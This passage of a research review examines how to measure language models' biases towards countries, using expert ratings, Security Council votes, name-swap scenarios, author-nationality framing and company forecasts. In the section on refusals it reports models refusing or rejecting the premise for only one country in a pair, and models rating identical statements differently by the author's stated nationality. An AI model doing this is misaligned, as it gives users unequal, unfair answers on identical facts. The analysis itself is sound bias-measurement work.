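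Random errors in the expert scores would also create some downward slope, even for a fully informed model. If experts happen to score a country too high, an accurate model will appear to rate it too low, and vice versa.

DeepSeek's rating of China is stronger evidence of a special case. Based on its line, DeepSeek's error should fall between about +4 and −13 points, depending on how free the country is, but it rated China nearly 20 points above the experts. The study suggests that authoritarian governments suppress critical reporting, which would leave some criticism out of the training text. But a gap shared by all models can't explain this result, because Gemini and Falcon leaned against China. The cause is probably something specific to DeepSeek's training.

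*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) more explicitly separates how closely models' ratings track experts' ratings from whether they are too high or too low. The expert ratings come from V-Dem, a project that covers features of each country's political system, such as media bias and the independence of courts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rated 171 countries on 54 V-Dem indicators for 2023. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama. These correlations don't show that GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, by 0.28 on average, while Llama rated 97% higher, by 0.5, on scales that typically run from 0 to 3 or 4.

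Both models nearly matched the experts on countries where the experts agreed closely, such as Denmark and Switzerland. Where the experts agreed much less, as on Rwanda and Libya, GPT-4o's ratings were further below the experts' ratings and Llama's were further above them.

This is roughly the pattern we would see if GPT-4o had a pessimistic general expectation and Llama an optimistic one, each with more influence where the model has less knowledge. A constant skew would also have affected Denmark. Denmark is near the top of the scale, so Llama had little room to overrate it, but GPT-4o had plenty of room to underrate it and mostly didn't. A harsher standard applied only to poor or undemocratic countries would still fit the results, since those are the countries experts find hard to rate.

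The two studies found different patterns of error. In the press freedom study, OpenAI's model was furthest below the experts on the freest countries, while in the V-Dem study it was closest to them on wealthy democracies. The model therefore seems unlikely to be harsh towards free countries in general, and the questionnaire and scoring probably affect the results a good deal.

Large errors about a country don't always mean that a model knows less about it, either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of social norms with different societies' ratings of 150 scenarios. After each society's average error was removed, the remaining errors about particular scenarios were smaller for more developed societies in all four models (correlations of −0.52 to −0.77). But most of this advantage disappeared after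 adjusting for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. In the equation, a country far from the general expectation gets a large error even if w is the same for every country.

The expert scores may also have been in the models' training data. Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem scores published after both models' training data ended, but the models could have been trained on earlier editions, and most countries change little in a year. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated almost the same task with newer models. The commercial model JEV came closer to the experts than GPT-4o or Llama had, but the 2023 scores had been public since 2024, so JEV may have been reproducing them from its training data. For the same reason, *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) treats its own match with V-Dem as agreement with a consensus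 the models probably learned from.

The expert consensus may be skewed. Weidmann and colleagues describe a dispute among political scientists over whether the reported worldwide decline of democracy partly reflects experts' pessimism. They therefore call the gap between model and expert ratings a "difference" rather than an error. If experts rate some countries too harshly, an accurate model will appear biased in favour of those countries, while a model that learned the experts' prejudices will appear unbiased.

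### Five tests against Security Council records

Recorded votes avoid this problem, because nobody disputes how a country voted. Choi and colleagues built their five tests on 722 United Nations Security Council records, which contain the draft texts, votes and minutes. They looked at the five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution by voting against it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

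| Test | What the model does | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Picks the more "irresponsible" or "uncooperative" of two members | A ranking built from votes |
| Keyword ranking | Ranks all five as contributors or worst actors on a topic | A ranking built from votes |
| Vote simulation | Votes on a failed draft as a member's representative | The member's real vote |
| Veto guess | Is told that an adopted resolution was vetoed, and names the likeliest member | No attributions to anyone |
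| Headlines | Writes neutral headlines about a failed draft | Equal similarity to headlines showing a member as supportive and as opposed |

Choi and colleagues conclude that, overall, the models' answers leaned towards opposing China and Russia and towards supporting the United States, the United Kingdom and France. How meaningful this result is varies greatly from test to test.

The vote simulation has the most reliable outside record to check against. The simulation covers the 66 drafts that failed. A model gets +1 if it predicts a yes where the country voted no, −1 for the opposite mistake, and plus or minus half a point for mistakes involving abstentions. A positive total means the model overstated the country's support.

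*As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the real votes on these drafts. We can use them to calculate what a model with no knowledge would score by always voting yes.

| Country | Real votes (yes / no / abstain) | Score for always voting yes | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 / 27 / 6 | 30 | 16.0 to 24.5 |
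| United Kingdom | 34 / 16 / 16 | 24 | 13.2 to 21.3 |
| France | 40 / 15 / 11 | 20.5 | 13.5 to 19.0 |
| Russia | 32 / 32 / 2 | 33 | −30.0 to 1.8 |
| China | 33 / 12 / 21 | 22.5 | −30.0 to 9.2 |

For France and the United Kingdom, the models did little better than they would have by always predicting a yes vote. They also slightly overpredicted support from ten elected members of the Council, in 38 of 40 combinations of country and model. So part of the apparent favour towards the Western powers comes from a general tendency to predict yes votes.

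The habit can't explain all of the results, because the models treated Russia and China differently on the same drafts. Both scores of −30 belong to GPT-4o-mini. The other three models scored close to zero for Russia and were somewhat too supportive for China, so the lean towards opposition in this test comes from one model. In the earlier paper's version, GPT-4o-mini had Russia vote against 63 of the 66 drafts, although Russia actually voted for 32 of them.

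A selective gap in a model's knowledge could produce this pattern without hostility. The United Kingdom voted against 16 of the failed drafts but vetoed none, because a no vote counts as a veto only when the draft would otherwise have passed. News reports cover vetoes but mostly leave out votes against drafts that were failing anyway. A model that had learned about the vetoes but not the other votes would overestimate how often the United Kingdom voted yes and how often Russia voted no.

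Totals near zero can also mislead, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* also measured accuracy on each draft, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Russia, GPT-4o-mini scored 41. Llama scored 72 and came close to Russia's real mix of votes, so it probably knew something about the country's behaviour.

### Who would have cast the veto?

The results were most lopsided when the models guessed which country had vetoed a resolution. All four often named Russia and almost never named the United Kingdom or France. No permanent member had voted against any of these resolutions, so Choi and colleagues treat each naming of a country as a sign of bias against it.

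But the models were asked who most likely cast a veto, and the five countries don't veto equally often. The Security Council veto list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library shows 38 vetoed drafts from 2013 to 2024, the period the earlier paper covers. Russia vetoed 30 of them and the United States the other eight. China joined Russia in 11. The models' guesses, given as rounded shares of all their answers, can be compared with that record.

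| | Russia | United States | China | UK and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts vetoed, 2013–2024 | 79% | 21% | 29% (always with Russia) | 0% |
| Mistral | 89% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama | 68% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 54% | 32% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 60% | 2% | 2% |

Three of the four models named Russia less often than its record justifies. Even Mistral's rate of 89% isn't clearly too high, because someone who knew only the overall record and wanted to be right as often as possible would name Russia every time. GPT-4o-mini's result is the oddest by this standard, because it tended to name the United States.

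The choice of period also affects the comparison. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 42 vetoes by Russia since 1990, 27 by the United States, 19 by China, and none by the United Kingdom or France. Those figures are close to Qwen3's mix of guesses.

The test also conflicts with the standard of fidelity that Choi and colleagues use elsewhere. The reference in this test is zero for everyone, which no model can match because it has to name somebody. An even split would meet the standard of equal treatment, but the model would have to ignore the information it has.

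None of this rules out hostility towards Russia. An overall veto rate is a crude benchmark because adopted resolutions cover different subjects from vetoed drafts. Six of the eight American vetoes, for example, concerned the Middle East and the Palestinian question. A fairer test would compare the models' guesses with the votes on each resolution. The evaluator could check, for instance, whether the models name the members that abstained, since an abstention suggests reluctance. It would be harder to defend a model that kept naming Russia even on resolutions that Russia voted for and another member did not.

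The headline test has a milder version of the same problem. The models saw the voting record before writing their neutral headlines. If Russia vetoed a draft, an accurate headline will probably mention the veto and so resemble the headlines that show Russia as an opponent. Russia's average score was slightly negative for every model (−0.018 to −0.037) and France's slightly positive (0.021 to 0.039), as one would expect if the headlines reported the votes correctly.

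### Can votes measure responsibility?

*As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* concluded that no objective reference was feasible for judgments such as "irresponsible", but the later paper builds one from votes. A language model first links each failed draft to functions of the Council, such as investigating disputes. For each function, a country gets 0.5 points for a yes vote, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a no vote. The method multiplies these points by a weight that depends on how many of the drafts on that function the country helped to write.

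The weight of a vote depends heavily on the share of drafts a country co-wrote. If it co-wrote 60%, a yes adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to its score and a no subtracts 0.6. If it co-wrote only 5%, a yes adds 0.475 and a no subtracts 0.05. Choi and colleagues reason that supporting one's own proposals is partly self-interested, but under these weights a country that seldom proposes anything can vote no with little effect on its score.

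The reference also counts a no vote as uncooperative. According to Security Council Report's *The Veto*, permanent members use vetoes to defend national interests or uphold a principle of their foreign policy. Whether a veto is irresponsible depends on the draft resolution. The reference excludes conduct outside the Council. On human rights, it ranks China first and the United States last, based only on votes on drafts that a language model had linked to the topic.

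Changing the reference can reverse the finding. The earlier paper asked models directly which members were more irresponsible, and reported a bias against the United States because the models named it so often. In the later paper, the models' answers to similar questions mostly matched the United States' voting-based ranking or were more favorable to the country than that ranking.

Rankings can also make ignorance look like bias, because a country in first place can only move down. In the keyword test, the reference puts China first on six of seven topics. A model that ranked the five members at random would place China below its reference rank on about 5.2 of the seven topics, and the real models did so on six or seven. The reference puts the United States fourth or fifth on every topic, so random ranking would raise it on about 4.8 topics, and the real models raised it on six or seven.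 Most of the apparent bias against China and for the United States could therefore come from ignorance, or from ranking by something other than votes.

Russia is the exception. Like the United States, it is near the bottom of the reference, and random ranking would raise it on about 4.8 topics, but the models raised it on two at most. If the models were only ignorant, they would have raised both countries. They may favour the United States, or they may be considering things that the votes leave out, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

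## Swapping country names while the facts stay the same

In a country-name swap, the evaluator writes a prompt that contains every relevant fact, asks the model for a judgment, then changes only the name of the country and asks again. Unlike a comparison with outside records, this doesn't require anyone to decide what a country deserves. Suppose a government shuts a newspaper for a week because it printed a leaked budget. If the model judges the closure excessive when the prompt names Peru, it should do the same when the prompt names Portugal.

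Supplying all the facts sets w to 1 in the illustrative equation, and the true value is the same in both prompts, so only the model's skew towards each country remains:

rating of A − rating of B = skew towards A − skew towards B

The model may also refuse or hedge for only one of the two countries. A difference between the answers therefore points to evaluative skew or a response policy, provided the prompt contains everything relevant and the model relies on it.

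Swapping country names measures only the difference between a model's biases on the two countries, so a model that is equally harsh on both will pass. The result also depends on which second country is used. In Bladon and Bent's dispute scenarios, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 favoured China over Japan at odds of about 80 to 1, but over Indonesia at only about 2 to 1. A test that paired China only with Indonesia would have missed most of the effect.

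The wording of a question can also produce a false difference. To guard against this, Bladon and Bent asked about each of their 79 scenarios in two ways: which country acted more justifiably, and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it leans towards the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. Only 31 scenarios passed a strict version of this check, and the main results are based on those.

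### What to change

Changing the actor, as in the newspaper example, tests whether a model judges the same conduct differently depending on who is responsible. An evaluator can instead change the nationality of a text's supposed author, which tests whether the model judges the same argument differently. A fictional control uses invented countries, which no model can know anything about, so differences between the answers give an estimate of how inconsistent the model is in general.

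Swaps that change two things at once are harder to interpret. *PowerBench* (2026) tests for bias in how models handle "power-shifting" requests. It gives the user's country in the system prompt (the model's background instructions) and names a target country in the request. Its main comparisons swap both countries together. Estimating the two effects separately showed that the target's country mattered more in some kinds of request, producing a bias against the United States, while the user's country mattered more in another kind, producing a bias in favour of the United States. In a control set, the two effects were about equal and cancelled out, so a result near zero doesn't mean that the model ignored the names.

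### Reversing the roles in a war crime

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped the actors in 61 scenarios about violations of international law, which they wrote with help from researchers in that field. In one scenario, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. Russia bombs Ukrainian civilians in one version, and the two countries trade places in the other. The death toll, the date and the invented place name (Eastville) stay the same. All the scenarios take place in the future, so they can't match events in the training data.

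The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue for the target. The study used 32 pairs of countries. In the 16 contested pairs, the countries were in active or recent conflict, such as Russia and Ukraine, or had political tensions, such as China and the United States. The other 16 pairs were controls. Eight paired real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight paired invented ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, each answered 600 contested and 200 control prompt pairs, for a total of 5,600.

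A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair on five dimensions: loaded language, how serious the harm appeared, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards applied and who got the blame. It scored each dimension from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3 (significant inconsistency, such as different legal conclusions from identical facts), for a total of 0 to 15. The last two columns of the table leave out contested pairs in which either answer refused the task or rejected the scenario's premise.

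| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Gap | Contested, no refusals | Contested, no rejected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
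| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.56 | 3.27 |

Every model was less even-handed on the contested pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points, and none of the gaps is plausibly due to chance.

The scores are easy to misread because two long answers will differ somewhat even when nothing important in the prompt has changed. To measure this difference, Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts and left the countries in the same roles. The judge's inconsistency scores were still 2.54 points on contested items and 2.25 on controls, compared with 3.78 and 2.82 for the same items with the countries swapped. The swap therefore added 1.24 points on contested items and 0.57 on controls.

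So about two thirds of the inconsistency on contested items had nothing to do with the swap. Swapping uncontested or invented countries also has some effect, and subtracting that effect leaves roughly 0.67 points that seem to come from the countries being rivals. That average is small on a 15-point scale, but some individual pairs show very large differences.

The baseline also changes which dimensions look important. Argument depth had the highest inconsistency score, but that score was nearly as high on control pairs and after rewording alone, so an evaluator who counted arguments would mostly have measured noise. Loaded language showed the largest average increase from control to contested pairs (0.31 points), followed by blame and severity.

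### Checking the model judge

Claude might have its own views about Russia or Israel, so Abboud and colleagues checked its scores in several ways. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave every model a higher score but ranked the seven models almost identically. The researchers also hid the countries from Claude by calling them "Country X" and "Country Y" and removing other clues. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points on contested pairs and 0.05 on fictional ones. The difference of about 0.2 points is the effect of knowing the countries, and it is smaller than the smallest gap in the table.

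Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Half were the pairs on which the two model judges disagreed most, and half were a random sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two people agreed with each other at 0.75 and with Claude at 0.50. On the random half, they agreed with each other at 0.81 and with Claude at 0.69. Claude seems reliable enough for comparing averages, but its score for any single pair could easily be wrong.

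One check, which needed no judge, had models rate the severity of a violation from 1 to 10. Their ratings for the two versions differed by 0.37 points on average for contested pairs and 0.22 for controls. This supports the main result, but the difference is tiny. The scenarios were so terrible that the median rating was 10, which left a biased model little room to rate the two versions differently. Milder acts, such as seizing a fishing boat, would probably make a better test of numerical ratings.

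Abboud and colleagues also checked which country benefited, which the total score doesn't show, by looking at pairs in which the judge's comments clearly favoured one side. Israel came out better than Iran in 89% of these, Ukraine better than Russia in 86%, and the United States better than China in 76%. China and Taiwan had the highest average inconsistency of any pair (5.33 points), but the answers favoured each of them about equally often. Different models may have favoured different sides, or the same models may have been uneven without consistently favouring either.

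These directions are less certain than the gaps. In a smaller sample, hiding the names from the judge cut the share of answers favouring the United States over China from 79% to 54%, while the share favouring Kosovo over Serbia barely changed. The test doesn't show whether Claude is prejudiced about some countries or needs to know which country is which to interpret an answer properly.

### Refusals and rejected premises

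A model can treat two countries unequally without judging either of them. It may refuse to analyse a scenario, or object that the events never happened or that one of the countries isn't a state. If it does this for only one version of the scenario, the judge counts it as unequal treatment, and such pairs scored 8.6 points on average.

This explains much of the result for Qwen3.5-122B, which rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of contested pairs. Excluding pairs with a refusal lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.56, and excluding pairs with a rejected premise instead lowered it to 3.27. That is only 0.42 points above the model's score on control pairs, although the control score still includes any refusals and rejected premises. Both Qwen models were also especially uneven in scenarios involving China.

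Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on contested pairs, but it refused 21.1% of the contested prompts. It refused just one of the two versions in 3.8% of pairs. Its other refusals covered both versions, which left little to compare.

A refusal reflects a model's response policy, but rejecting a premise can also involve its knowledge. When the prompt described Saudi Arabia bombing an apartment building in Yemen, Qwen3.5-397B analysed the attack as described. When the countries were swapped, it pointed out that Yemen's armed forces can't drop 2,000-pound bombs, then gave much the same legal analysis. The judge scored this as favouring Yemen, but a reader could equally see it as a correct remark about Yemen's air power.

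Abboud and colleagues call this the "accuracy channel" and tested it first by telling the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate. This lowered the score of Qwen3.5-122B by 1.08 points, Qwen3.5-397B by 0.58 and MiniMax-M2.7 by 0.43, but had no clear effect on the other four models. They then moved the scenarios to 2023, a year the training data covers, so that the models could more easily detect that the events had not happened. Scores rose by 1.19 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.68 for MiniMax-M2.7.

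Part of the gap in these models therefore comes from their tendency to correct scenarios that conflict with what they learned in training. Users still get unequal answers, but training such a model to favor neither country would not help much if the problem is that it doesn't answer hypotheticals as stated.

### Putting every country into the same sentence

Comparing long answers limits how many countries a study can cover. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) instead asked models to label single sentences. The four tasks about countries covered sentiment towards a country, its diplomatic credibility, its resilience in a humanitarian crisis and whether it had broken international law.

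GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each with a gap for the name. Each sentence is supposed to contain enough information to determine the correct label. In one, a country announces an ambitious plan but cannot support its funding claims when partners ask for verification. The correct label is "not credible", whether the gap contains Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered 16 open-weight models, three languages and four prompt formats. Including similar tests of politicians and companies, it produced 1.9 billion data points.

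The score for a country on a given sentence is:

score = (label value for this country − average over all countries) / standard deviation over all countries

The label value is the average of the possible labels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, with favourable labels counted as positive. A score of +1 therefore means the name moved the model's prediction one standard deviation further towards the favourable label than the average name did.

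Averaged over all sentences and tasks, Sweden (+0.62), Denmark (+0.60) and Norway (+0.58) scored highest, while North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) scored lowest. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. The richest countries scored higher than the poorest on all four tasks, with the largest gap on humanitarian resilience.

Israel's results show why the tasks need separate scores. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. Averaging all four gives almost exactly zero, which would wrongly suggest that the country's name had no effect. The single number s that the illustrative equation gives each country is clearly too simple here. A model may associate a country with several things, and the task determines which association matters.

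Sentences written by a language model may not resemble the text that people use models to analyse. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on real news, tweets, financial text and fact-checked claims, after masking the names and having GPT-5.1 rewrite any details that revealed who was involved. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the correlation between scores from real and synthetic text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This strongly supports the method in general, but the comparison covered politicians, parties, companies and news sources, not countries.

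The formula also makes it hard to tell how much the names matter in practice. Suppose a sentence plainly shows that a country isn't credible, and a model gives the label "credible" an average probability of 2% across country names, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the probability for Sweden is 3%, Sweden scores +1 on that sentence, even though the model would choose the correct label for Sweden and nearly every other country. The scores show that names shift predictions in a consistent direction, but not how often a country gets the wrong label.

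The size of the audit doesn't solve this problem. The same sentences also recur for every country and model, so the 1.9 billion results are not all independent tests.

Elbouanani and colleagues found more bias in larger models, but Abboud and colleagues found that the larger model was more even-handed in both model families they could compare. Two families are too few to settle how size affects bias, and the two studies measure different things. A small model that gives erratic answers would do badly in the comparison of legal essays, but its errors might largely average out over a thousand sentences.

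### Changing the author's nationality

A writer's nationality should not affect how good an argument is, so changing the stated author looks like a cleaner test than changing the country whose actions are being assessed. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral this way. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the sovereignty of Taiwan. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt gave no source in one condition, and in others it attributed the statement to an unspecified person, a person from China, France or the United States, or a language model.

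The models largely agreed with the statements, and with one another, when they had no information about the source. All four agreed less with the statements when told the author was "a person from China". *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint of the study, reports the largest drop for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by about 6 percentage points across all topics compared with no source. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 5, but that could have been chance.

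In one example, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare was 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

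Germani and Spitale argue that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and judge the statement in light of that position. They do not attribute the results to hostility toward foreigners. The results by topic support this explanation. Naming a Chinese author had no visible effect on environmental topics but a large effect on Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and media freedom, where the statements clashed with Beijing's views. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was described as Chinese.

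A direct test would use statements that defend the Chinese government's position. If the models are biased against Chinese authors, attributing these statements to one should still reduce agreement. If agreement instead depends on whether the opinion fits the author's country, it should rise.

Under either explanation, the model shows evaluative skew, because it rates the same text differently based on a nationality. But the skew may depend on knowledge. A model can mark down a Chinese supporter of Taiwanese independence for departing from China's official position only if it knows that position, so a model that knew less about China might pass this test more easily.

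### Swapping labels on real history

Swapping names is riskier when the events really happened. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 disputed historical events involving the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, they prepared a neutral summary and two opposing national accounts. On the Greek Civil War, for example, the American account presents US support as a defence of democracy, while the Soviet account presents Western support as interference in a popular movement. The model had to choose one account, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading.

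When the accounts had no labels, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one 81% of the time. This doesn't establish bias because, as Choi and colleagues point out, the study has no ground truth. The American accounts of these events might have been more accurate or better written.

Each account was then correctly labeled with the country whose view it gave. Without labels, GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, had chosen the American account over the Chinese one 71% of the time. With labels, this fell to 14%, while "both equally correct" rose from 14% to 62%. The labels added no information about the events, so the most likely explanation is that the model has a policy of responding cautiously when a prompt sets two named countries against each other. The effect was not universal, since GPT-4o-mini still chose the American account 71% of the time with labels.

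Finally, Salnikov and colleagues swapped the labels, presenting the American account as China's and the Chinese account as America's. The table shows the share of answers about events involving the United States and China in which the model rejected both accounts.

| Model | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 0% | 67% |
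| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 26% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Rejecting both accounts after the swap is arguably the right answer, although Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swap may have confused the models. One of the events, for example, is the early American sanctions against China. A text that defends those sanctions becomes misleading when it is labeled as the Chinese position, and a model with knowledge of the history should reject it. High rates of rejection may therefore be a sign of knowledge, and GigaChat's low rate could reflect ignorance or a tendency to ignore labels. The percentages are also rough, because they come from only 14 events, each put to the models three times.

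### How knowledge gets back in

In practice a prompt never contains every relevant fact, and the country's name lets the model fill in the rest.

Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly can give different answers when the country names are swapped. Suppose a report contains evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if a country broke a treaty as if it didn't. If the country's past record suggests even odds of a breach, the probability after reading the report is 20/21, or about 95%. If another country has a better record, with odds of 1 to 4, its probability is 5/6, or about 83%. A model with no skew would therefore give probabilities 12 points apart for the two countries based on the same report.

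If the evidence were 1,000 times as likely under a breach as without one, the two probabilities would be 99.9% and 99.6%. An evaluator could therefore repeat a swap with increasingly strong evidence, and a difference that comes from the countries' records should shrink towards zero. If a model still finds one country guilty and excuses the other when the evidence is overwhelming, its knowledge of their records is no longer a good explanation.

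Swapping country names can also change how plausible a scenario is, especially for contested pairs. A Swedish attack on Norway is about as far-fetched as a Norwegian attack on Sweden, so a model that objects to one will probably object to both. But Saudi Arabia has a modern air force and Yemen does not, so swapping their names can make a realistic scenario implausible. The gap between contested and control pairs therefore includes a difference in plausibility as well as any favouritism. Using scenarios that either side could realistically carry out would reduce this problem. Abboud and colleagues suggest having people rate the plausibility of each version, but leave that to future work.

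Fictional countries are useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary for no political reason. Without them, an evaluator might have attributed all 3.75 points that GPT-OSS-20B scored on control pairs to bias. But fictional countries can't show why real names add to the score. Abboud and colleagues concede that a real name may bring in historical or legal associations, make a scenario seem more or less plausible, or trigger a safety policy, and that fictional pairs "cannot fully separate these potential sources". Inventing a company doesn't help with this if the prompt places it in a real country, because the country's name still has the same associations.

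Invented names aren't perfectly neutral either. In the pair Aurelia and Ferrum, 76% of the 37 answers with a clear direction favoured Aurelia. With so few answers, this may be partly chance. But Aurelia comes from a Latin word for golden and Ferrum is Latin for iron, so a model could plausibly associate Ferrum with an aggressor. Using many invented names and assigning them to the roles at random would reduce the effect of such connotations.

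A model can also look fair because it has little information about the countries involved. Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a war from 1998 to 2000, yet their average inconsistency score was 2.89 points, the lowest of any contested pair and the same as the average for the controls. Russia and Ukraine scored 5.24. Abboud and colleagues suggest that such differences may reflect how prominent a conflict is in the training data, or safeguards specific to some models. If prominence is the reason, the models were even-handed about Ethiopia and Eritrea partly because they had little information about them, and a model trained on more material about the two countries might treat them less equally.

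## Supplying the missing facts

An evaluator can keep the countries fixed and change what the model knows about them, rather than swapping country names and trying to keep the facts fixed. The evaluator asks for ratings from memory, then asks again with the relevant facts in the prompt, and measures the gap between countries each time. The evaluator attributes the part of the gap that disappears to missing information, and the rest to judgment or response policy. Suppose the model rates country B 1.25 points above an equally deserving country A from memory, but only 0.25 points above it when given the facts. The evaluator would then attribute 1 point to missing information and 0.25 to judgment or response policy.

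Economists reason in the same way about statistical discrimination. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that better information about a person can in principle reduce or remove it.

The most detailed application to language models is about companies. Their share prices and earnings later become public, so an evaluator can check the forecasts against them.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

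In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They gave the models each company's name and stock code, and told them to act as a financial analyst and not to use current online data. The models forecast each company's share price and earnings per share for December 31, 2024, about six months after their training data ended. They also wrote a short description of each business, which the researchers scored for tone by counting positive and negative financial words.

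ChatGPT was more optimistic on all three. Its price forecasts averaged 2.4 RMB (Chinese yuan) higher, or 12.5% of the mean share price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 RMB higher, and its descriptions were about 0.4 standard deviations more positive. Cao and colleagues call this "foreign bias", because human investors usually favour companies from their own country.

A difference between two models' forecasts doesn't show which model is wrong, so the forecasts need to be compared with actual outcomes. ChatGPT's price forecasts missed by 12.3% more than DeepSeek's. Based on the published averages, ChatGPT's mean price forecast was about 22.0 RMB and DeepSeek's was about 19.6, against an actual mean of 19.3. Both models overestimated earnings on average, ChatGPT at about 1.17 RMB and DeepSeek at about 0.77, against an actual 0.59, so part of the optimism was common to both.

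Neither model forecast prices well. Bohui Zhang (2026), in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a finance conference, calculated that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 RMB, nearly half the mean share price. The main Chinese share indices rose by only 13 to 18% over those six months, so someone who just repeated the June price would probably have done better. The prompt didn't include the June price, and the models probably often lacked it. Some of the "optimism" could therefore reflect outdated share prices.

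### Three explanations and their predictions

Cao and colleagues consider three possible causes. The first is that ChatGPT lacks information, either because news about Chinese companies is missing from its training data or because it learned that news too weakly to use it. If so, the difference should be largest where American coverage is thinnest, and it should shrink when both models receive the Chinese news.

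The second possible explanation is alignment, meaning that post-training gave the two models different response policies. ChatGPT might have learned to give upbeat answers whenever a prompt names a Chinese company. In that case, the difference should also appear for companies that don't exist.

The third is elicitation, meaning that the models react differently to how someone asks. The difference should then change with the prompt's language or format, the model version, or access to search.

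Evaluative skew doesn't fit neatly into this list, because a model could learn a more lenient standard for Chinese companies from its pretraining text. That skew would be neither missing information nor a product of post-training.

The table shows how far ChatGPT's answers exceeded DeepSeek's in each test. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance. Amounts are in RMB, except those for American companies.

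| Test | Share price | Earnings per share | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.112 |
| Chinese news supplied | −0.80* | 0.02* | 0.011* |
| 5,844 American companies | −0.15* | −0.10* | 0.029* |
| 100 invented companies | −0.23* | 0.08* | 0.002* |
| Prompt in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.079 |
| Web search allowed | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| ChatGPT-5 nano instead of 4.1 | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.054 |
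| Forecast 12 months ahead | 1.85 | 0.32 | not tested |

### Does the difference follow the news?

Over the two years before the models' training data ended, the average company in the sample appeared in 26.9 articles in a database of Chinese financial news and 1.7 in a database of American and other international news. For negative articles the figures were 14.6 and 0.8. Cao and colleagues measured the imbalance for each company like this:

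news gap = (Chinese articles − US articles) / (Chinese articles + US articles)

They calculated the gap separately for good and bad news. A company with nine negative articles in the Chinese press and one in the American press has a bad-news gap of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. If all the bad news is in the Chinese press, the gap is 1.

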